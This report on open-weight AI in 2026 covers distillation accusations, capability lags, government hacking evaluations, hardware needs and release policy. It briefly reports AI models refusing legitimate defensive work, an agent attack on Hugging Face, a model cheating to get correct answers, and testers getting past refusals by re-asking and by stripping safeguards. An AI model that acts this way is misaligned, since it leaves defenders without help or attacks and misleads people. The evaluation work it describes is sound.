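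Later counts were much higher. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges since April, Tom's Hardware reported. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, 23 million over the same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in 14 days to DeepSeek, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic named seven companies. Three US agencies, including the FBI, had named six in an advisory of 8 September, and on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

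The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed published its report, and Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* by 25 June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). DeepSeek responded to an earlier version of the charge in 2025, telling *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It conceded that V3's training text, gathered from the web, contained some AI-written material.

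In September, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, which introduces a similar statement from July, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries.

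The July statement concerned Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, had said Moonshot made it by distilling Fable, Anthropic's most advanced public model. Researchers quickly objected that he had given no evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). The dates also weaken his claim, since Fable had been public for only 15 days when K3 appeared. But Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research found that K3 called itself Claude in a notable share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that Claude's text was in the training data. It cannot show that the text came from Fable, or that Moonshot collected it deliberately,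 because many of Claude's answers are on the web.

Anthropic makes a stronger case that the campaigns happened. It says it traced accounts through IP addresses, payment patterns and request data, and that partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. Outsiders cannot check those records, but OpenAI and the US agencies make similar claims.

Anthropic says China's AI advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and uses this to defend the chip export controls it has long supported. But counts of exchanges can't establish whether copying explains that progress. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also says that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector.

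All the named companies are substantial developers with their own computing resources, so the allegations don't show that a small group could do the same. They still matter for the number of actors because several of these companies publish their weights, so anyone can download a model with any capabilities that Moonshot, for example, copies. Distillers may also get less data in the future. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic claimed in October that new safeguards had reduced the data distillers get by 90% to 99%, though this is an early result from the company selling the product.

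### How good are the copies?

Epoch AI's essay lists scores for R1 and several Qwen models trained on R1's outputs. MATH is a set of competition problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice science exam written by experts.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-weight copy | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 7-billion-weight copy | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
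| 1.5-billion-weight copy | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest distilled model scores respectably on MATH, but it gets little more than a third of R1's score on AIME, and on GPQA it does little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A reader who saw only the MATH column would badly overrate it. The table also somewhat overstates the gains from distillation, because the Qwen models could already solve some of these problems before they were trained on R1's answers.

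All three tests have short answers that a program can check, but a cyberattack or a laboratory project takes many dependent steps, so small differences in reliability compound. Suppose the original gets each step right 99% of the time and the copy 97%. Over 100 steps without a chance to correct mistakes, the original succeeds in 37% of attempts and the copy in 5%. Real systems can notice and repair some errors, so the true gap could be smaller, but a benchmark of single questions would barely show it.

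There is little direct evidence on long tasks. In an essay, Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks, and notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. Epoch AI also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A copier would still have to pay for that training.

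A distiller can also copy only what the teacher will output. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters, which block offensive hacking requests, are one reason K3 did worse at such hacking than its general scores would predict. That is plausible, but the filters don't necessarily stop trailing developers from gaining hacking ability. Ruberry reports a warning from Anthropic that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Anthropic's Mythos model in hacking. According to Infobae, Anthropic also says that Z.ai tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities and gave up. If both accounts are right, Z.ai probably got much of that ability another way, perhaps through its own reinforcement learning.

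### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Anyone who downloads a model can cheaply remove the safeguards trained into it, so tests of the model as released are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could turn it into. To estimate this for gpt-oss before OpenAI published it in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues adapted the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had real expertise and the seven-figure budget mentioned above but could not have trained such a model from scratch.

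The adapted model scored lower overall on OpenAI's internal tests than o3, the company's closed reasoning model of that spring. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The adapted model also fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

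The results were less reassuring on four outside biology evaluations from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, where the adapted model did about as well as o3 on average. Wallace and colleagues did not adapt the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in releasing the model, but its researchers used the company's best internal training methods, which few attackers could match in 2025. The result is therefore fairly good evidence about gpt-oss. It is much weaker evidence about later releases, because how capable an attacker can make a model depends heavily on the one they start with. By July 2026, anyone willing to assemble the hardware could start from Kimi K3, which The Insider reports was ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks.

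## How far do downloadable models trail the best, and what machines do they need?

In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly 3 to 8 months, depending on the model and the test. The largest open-weight models need a rack of specialised chips. Models small enough for a gaming PC were 6 to 12 months behind when Epoch AI last measured them, in 2025.

### How to compute a lag

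A capability lag is the number of months between the release of an open model and the release of the first closed model that reached the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures it with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

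Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 by then, and the lag does not reflect that nine-point difference. The lag measures how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's level of ability, not how long open developers will take to reach 60. If a closed model suddenly jumps ahead, the lag that day stays the same even though the difference in ability has grown.

An open model's lag behind the best models is shortest at release. Suppose a new open model arrives every four months and is three months behind at release. The lag grows to seven months just before the next one arrives, and averages five.

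### General ability

Epoch AI avoids this problem by measuring the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and found the latest date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three in an earlier Epoch AI analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

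Four months is at the short end of what these data support, because "not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times with resampled benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's central score had to be higher, the average lag would be six months. The difference in score averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

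Epoch AI gives two more reasons to think the figure is too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. Closed developers also do not always release their most capable models, so the real frontier may be further ahead.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar number by a different method. It uses data from METR, a research group that measures models' time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. By Mozilla's fit, open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. Closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can.

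In the same fit, the horizons of open models double every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That is hard to believe, because their developers learn partly by copying the leaders. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. It also campaigns for open source, which could bias its estimate, but the estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found longer lags. In May, CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then a week old, was about eight months behind the best models. DeepSeek had presented it as roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, but CAISI placed it closer to GPT-5, except in mathematics. CAISI later rated GLM-5.2 as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

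CAISI also reported that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening. The Decoder notes that the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady gap, and suspects that the agency has a political agenda. Even so, if developers tune their models for public benchmarks, one would expect the models to do worse in outside tests than in the developers' own reports.

The measured lag also depends on the index used. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* recalculates a lag chart using ECI in place of the Artificial Analysis index and gets a noticeably different curve. In the Artificial Analysis version, the lag seemed to collapse at the end.

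The lag also varies by skill. Mozilla lists Kimi K3 at 88.3 on a test of computer terminal work, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On professional knowledge work, Fable 5 leads K3 by 92 Elo points, so it would win about 63% of comparisons under the usual Elo formula. Vendors ran most of these tests themselves. On a test that required finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

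### AISI's study of hacking ability

A general index is a poor guide to any one dangerous ability. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public measurement of how far open-weight models trail the best models in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with closed models from the preceding year.

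The first part used 70 short tasks. They covered finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program works. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need:

- 18 for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge
- 25 for someone with one to three years in security
- 19 for someone with three to ten years
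- 8 for someone with more than ten

Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026, at all four levels. Clark (2026) puts the gap to Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months in *Import AI 465*. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The top-level result is based on only eight tasks, but AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, and the open models still matched the same closed models.

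The second part tested whole attacks on simulated networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines across four subnetworks, and the attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models of its time. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for one step or because it lost track of a long plan.

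AISI concludes that open models are 4 to 7 months behind in hacking. Its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. The narrowing looks real for the models it tested, but it may not last. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

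4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* describes another research team's measurements of time horizons on offensive security tasks. Ten professionals helped estimate how long each task takes a person. The team estimated that the earlier GLM-5 trailed the best models by 5.7 months, which is within AISI's range.

The open models were also cheaper to run. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices:

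| Model | One range run of 100 million tokens | One short task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The right-hand column compares Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. These are presumably the easier tasks, so the savings on hard tasks could differ. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, whose charges may not match the advertised prices. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August. Even if the largest increase applied to the whole bill, a DeepSeek task would cost about $1.29, roughly a tenth of the Opus 4.5 price.

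Safeguards barely affected the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past this by asking again.

Unlike real networks, the ranges had no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made them easier to attack. AISI also says its results can't be used to judge other dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons.

### Kimi K3 and the token limit

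Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together before its weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it much worse at hacking than the best closed models.

The largest difference was on ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a known flaw and must build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. It earns credit in stages, from crashing the software to running any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but never reached the final stage. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

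On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge. K3 therefore probably did less than half of the work on a typical run, even though it passed the halfway step.

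These results are compatible with a lag of a few months. The earlier study looked for older closed models of similar ability, while this one measured the gap to the newest closed models, after the jumps in April. The Decoder considers the K3 results consistent with AISI's range of 4 to 7 months.

Critics object that the limit of 100 million tokens understated K3's ability. K3 uses a lot of tokens, so it may have run out while still making progress. They add that the limit counts text the model rereads from a stored copy at each step, so it is less generous than it sounds. AISI partly agrees. Its earlier study said that its setup probably underestimates open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

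The objection is strongest for an attacker who cares about money. At the prices in AISI's study, the $85 cost of one Opus run would buy about 185 million tokens from GLM-5.2 and over 7 billion from DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an equal token limit gives the cheaper model a smaller budget in dollars. But the token limit on the network range can't explain why K3 never reached the final stage on ExploitBench. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models when the limit was twenty times higher. Step 17 is best treated as a minimum for K3, but K3 probably does trail the leaders.

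### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of ECI to place the model at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That index combined about fifteen benchmarks when Epoch AI introduced it in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, and most of them test how well a model builds exploits.

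Anthropic's tests suggest a shorter lag for at least one skill. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, so on this measure an open model took about four months to nearly match a closed model that had made one of the largest jumps on record.

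Anthropic wants tighter control of such releases, so it has a reason to stress how dangerous a rival's model is. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the K3 evaluation. Mythos Preview succeeded in 14% of Anthropic's attempts, while the leading models in the government tests reached the final stage on nearly half of the flaws. The two tests may have differed in the tools, the number of attempts or the models involved. Comparing models' scores across evaluations is therefore unreliable, even on the same benchmark.

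Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three at least once each, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular first saw similar progress from a closed model with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

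In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorised from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can spot what has changed, which is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memorisation probably inflates the scores of both open and closed models more than it distorts the lag between them.

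For hacking, a four-month lag looks like the low end, and six or seven months is a better working estimate for the open models of late 2026.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed to hold a model's weights depends on how many there are and how precisely the machine stores each one:

memory for weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

Weights are usually stored as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, but users can round them to shorter numbers, a process called quantisation. Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes per weight for a typical model rounded to 4 bits. At that size, a model with 32 billion weights shrinks from 64 gigabytes to about 17. Rounding further saves more memory but tends to make the answers worse.

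The machine also needs memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the model has read and written so far. Epoch AI allows 6.6 gibibytes (a binary unit about 7% larger than a gigabyte) for a text of 8,000 tokens, and another 2 gibibytes for the software.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500 in August 2025, has 32 gigabytes (29.8 gibibytes) of memory. The cache and software use some of it, leaving 21.2 gibibytes for the model, enough for roughly 40 billion weights at 0.54 bytes each. The older RTX 4090 can hold about 27 billion weights.

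Reasoning models produce much longer outputs. Epoch AI estimates that an output of 20,000 tokens expands the cache to about 15 gibibytes, which by the same arithmetic cuts the RTX 5090's limit to about 25 billion weights. Long, many-step tasks are therefore harder to run on a gaming card than short questions. A user can move part of the model into the computer's ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

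### What one gaming card can run

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any kind. It drew a trend line through each group's scores and measured the average time between the lines. The lag depended on the measure:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam | 7.3 months |
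| GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where people vote between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. The table is consistent with this, since the lag is longest on LM Arena, the only measure based on people's votes on answers to their own questions. Votes are also an imperfect measure, however, and the small models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

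Epoch AI's list of its open-model research, which runs to the end of October 2026, has no newer measurement for consumer hardware. The closest thing to an update is from Mozilla, which found in September 2026 that the best model able to run on one GPU (the kind of chip used in both gaming cards and AI servers) scored 23 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index. The best model able to run on one server scored 10 points below the top model.

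Mozilla does not convert these gaps into months. GLM-5.2's nine-point gap in June corresponded to a lag of 3.4 months, so a 23-point gap probably means a much longer lag, though the two may not grow in proportion. Mozilla's "one GPU" may also include data-centre chips with far more memory than a gaming card, in which case models that run on a gaming card would trail by even more. The 2025 figure of 6 to 12 months could well be too short for late 2026.

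### Servers and clusters

Kimi K3 is far too big for a gaming card. Forkast (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.5 terabytes even at 0.54 bytes each. Nineteen 80-gigabyte chips could just hold them. Such chips usually come eight to a server, so a practical minimum is three servers with 24 chips, which leaves about 400 gigabytes for the cache and software. A mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but not memory, because any of the weights may be needed for the next token.

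Smaller versions of recent models fit on a single server. Z.ai also made GLM-5.3 Flash available to download. It has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 0.54 bytes each, the weights take up 173 gigabytes, so four 80-gigabyte chips are enough. At two bytes each, they would fill all 640 gigabytes of an eight-chip server and leave no room for the cache.

The server prices in this table are based on a chip price of $30,000 to buy or $2 to $3 an hour to rent. The purchase prices leave out networking, electricity and the rest of the server.

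| Machine | Price | Recent model that fits | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming card, 32 GB | Under $2,500 | Google's Gemma 4 (31 billion weights, 17 GB) | 6 to 12 months in August 2025 |
| One server, eight 80 GB chips | $240,000, or $16 to $24 an hour | GLM-5.3 Flash (320 billion weights, 173 GB) | No figure in months; the best model was 10 index points below the top in September 2026 |
| Small cluster, 24 chips | $720,000, or $48 to $72 an hour | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion weights, 1.5 TB) | About 4 months for the best open models of any size, before K3 |

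The models listed are examples that fit on each machine. The lags are for the best model each machine can run, which may not be the one listed. Prices in the first two rows differ by a factor of about 100. Most individuals with a serious interest could afford the gaming card, while the cluster costs as much as a house. These prices cover running only one copy of a model.

### Renting

Renting a cluster for Kimi K3 instead of buying one costs about $8,000 to $12,000 for a week of continuous use, at the assumed rates. Someone who needs the model only occasionally can pay a hosting company by the token, which is how AISI's range run with DeepSeek V4 Pro could cost as little as $1.19.

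Many people seem to use open models this way. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, had open weights. Running a model privately is harder than downloading it. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, and 23% named the complexity of deploying and hosting them.

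But renting again gives a provider some control over how the model is used. A company that rents out bare chips sees less than one that hosts the model, because customers run the model themselves, but it still knows who is paying and how many chips they use. Neither kind of provider has to be the model's developer, so customers may have many to choose from, which leaves room for the safety arbitrage that Chan expects.

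An actor who wants a model that no company can monitor or switch off has to own the machine it runs on. Most individuals are therefore limited to models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, which trail the best models by longer than larger downloadable models do.

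## Can developers and governments keep capable weights from being published?

Any limit on open weights has to take effect before release, because a developer cannot recall them afterwards. Even if the developer deletes the original files, downloaded copies keep working, and anyone who has one can post it again. Many people also post altered versions. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a term for models modified to stop them refusing requests, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

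Licences add little protection, because an anonymous attacker can ignore them. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists the conditions that some developers attach, such as forbidden uses or a separate agreement for companies above a certain revenue. A developer can sue a company that breaks these terms, though Lambert says many of them have never been tested in court.

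### Switching off a hosted model

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can withdraw the model from everyone at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

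Two weeks later Commerce dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Commerce also reversed the ban on Fable 5. The legal basis for the restrictions had been weak. A customer who sends questions to a hosted model never receives the weights, and a Harvard Law Review blog essay points out that Commerce's export bureau had said potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

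The directive covered only access to hosted models, not published weights, and it may have made open weights more attractive. A commentary in Lawfare describes a loss of trust among foreign customers that will be hard to repair. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers around the world to use open-weight models.

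### The least restrictive developer

An ability becomes downloadable as soon as one developer that can build it decides to publish. Suppose k developers can build a model with some dangerous ability, and each independently withholds the weights with probability q. The chance that all of them withhold is q^k, so the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − q^k

If five developers each independently withhold their weights 90% of the time, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers it is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%. To keep the chance below 5% with only five developers, each would have to withhold about 99% of the time. Falling training costs increase the number of developers every year, so each has to become more cautious to keep the risk constant.

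Treating the five developers as equally cautious is a simplification. If four always withhold their weights and the fifth publishes half the time, the chance that some weights are published is 50%, and the other four cannot lower it by being more cautious.

The decisions are not independent either. If all five developers followed a common rule and always made the same choice, each withholding 90% of the time, the chance of a release would be only 10%. Competition can have the opposite effect, because a developer may gain most from publishing when its rivals hold back and it has the market for open models to itself. If no two developers ever released together, the five 10% chances would add up to a 50% chance of a release.

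Imitation can also change q. Once one company has published a model with some ability, a second can reasonably say that its own release adds little danger. OpenAI partly relied on this reasoning when it published gpt-oss in 2025. A well-known company that withholds its weights may likewise make it easier for others to do so.

Weights can also spread without the developer's consent, through leaks or theft. If each of the five developers also has a 2% chance of a leak, the chance that the weights become public rises from 41% to 47%. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. A spy agency that steals weights would more likely keep them to itself, which adds one holder instead of millions.

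When the leading developer withholds a model, similarly capable weights stay unpublished until a developer willing to publish them catches up. Based on the lags measured in 2026, that usually takes several months.

### The dispute in Washington

US officials had considered restricting Chinese open-weight models several times before the summer of 2026. Their ideas included a trade blacklist and an order making American companies that hosted the models liable for security breaches, according to Axios reporting summarised in PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked every proposal. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, senior officials discussed sanctions, the blacklist again, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting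 relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

On 24 July a group of companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter against such restrictions, with 77 signatories by PPC Land's count. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they called prohibition the wrong remedy. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since closed models can be breached too. They asked the government to fund computing for start-ups and researchers, and to avoid early restrictions that would push development abroad.

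Anthropic did not sign. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. He opposed stopping American businesses from using Chinese models because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This is a strong objection to most of the options under discussion in Washington. A ban on use or hosting would have made Chinese models less convenient for law-abiding companies but left the files available on servers elsewhere.

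Amodei proposed three other measures: tighter limits on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He acknowledged that the tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part. He also rejected the signatories' claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

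Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and told the New York Times that it was mostly about market power.

On 4 August the White House told AI companies that its new testing framework would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the framework is voluntary and applies only to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though it could later cover open-weight models if they make a breakthrough. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October Washington had not blacklisted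 any Chinese developer over distillation and was instead relying on procurement bans and support for American open models.

The exemption covers open-weight models, for which testing matters most because their developers cannot correct a mistake after release. Open models trail closed ones, so the government will often have already tested a closed model of similar ability, which narrows the gap in testing. But that test may have been run with the closed model's safeguards in place, and an attacker can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

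The government can also try to reduce k, the number of developers able to build such a model. On 15 November Commerce issued a rule restricting foreign companies' use of advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale. The rule had not yet taken effect when WilmerHale described it three days later. The new rule also formally rescinded a January 2025 rule that would have controlled exports of some closed weights but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, excluded published weights altogether.

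### What openness offers

Researchers who study how models work, or how to make them harder to misuse, often have to alter the weights directly. Closed developers rarely allow outsiders to do this. Lambert, who builds open models, argues that openness is the basis of scientific progress in AI and helps safety in the long run.

Open weights also lower prices and keep a few companies from controlling who may use AI. More than 200 start-ups warned the government on 22 July that restrictions could give the largest AI companies a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. A company that runs a model on its own machines can keep confidential data there, and no supplier or government can cut off its access overnight. Anthropic's customers lost access that way in June.

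The best evidence that defenders benefit from open weights comes from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, but the model's safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. They switched to Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly", Hugging Face's head of machine learning told CNBC (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*). Developers of closed models could meet some of this need by approving trusted defenders in advance, but many small organisations will never be approved, and an organisation under attack has no time to apply.

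The programmer who blogs as antirez uses the same incident to argue that open weights are the mildest of AI's serious risks. He expects the first grave accident to happen inside a leading laboratory while its staff are testing a new model. He may be right about that, but his argument is weaker for later accidents, because open models reach the same ability some months later and many more people can then make the same mistake.

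### China's draft rules and the developers' own limits

All four 2026 models on Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases came from Chinese companies, so the Chinese government has more direct power than the US government over whether the next one is released.

In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates or mutates malware, along with restrictions on AI tools that find software flaws. Ding and Anderson report for Bloomberg that the draft could also restrict overseas deployment of language models that officials judge to be "world-leading". If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, much as the United States once treated publishing encryption software, they would bind every Chinese developer at once, which would be close to the common rule in the arithmetic above, at least within one country. Safety may not be the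 only motive. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these hacking abilities as strategic assets.

About a week after the proposal, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. The Indian Express reported that Moonshot had removed hacking material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general programming skills. Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Because the company changed the training data, it must have made the decision well before the draft rules came out.

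Other Chinese developers also became more cautious. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Safety may not have been the only reason, since withholding the weights also steers customers towards Alibaba's paid service. The company still publishes smaller models, including one with 35 billion weights in early December.

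DeepSeek went furthest in writing. On 3 December it published a policy that rates each new model separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describe three levels:

| Level | Ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
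|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | Routine assessment |
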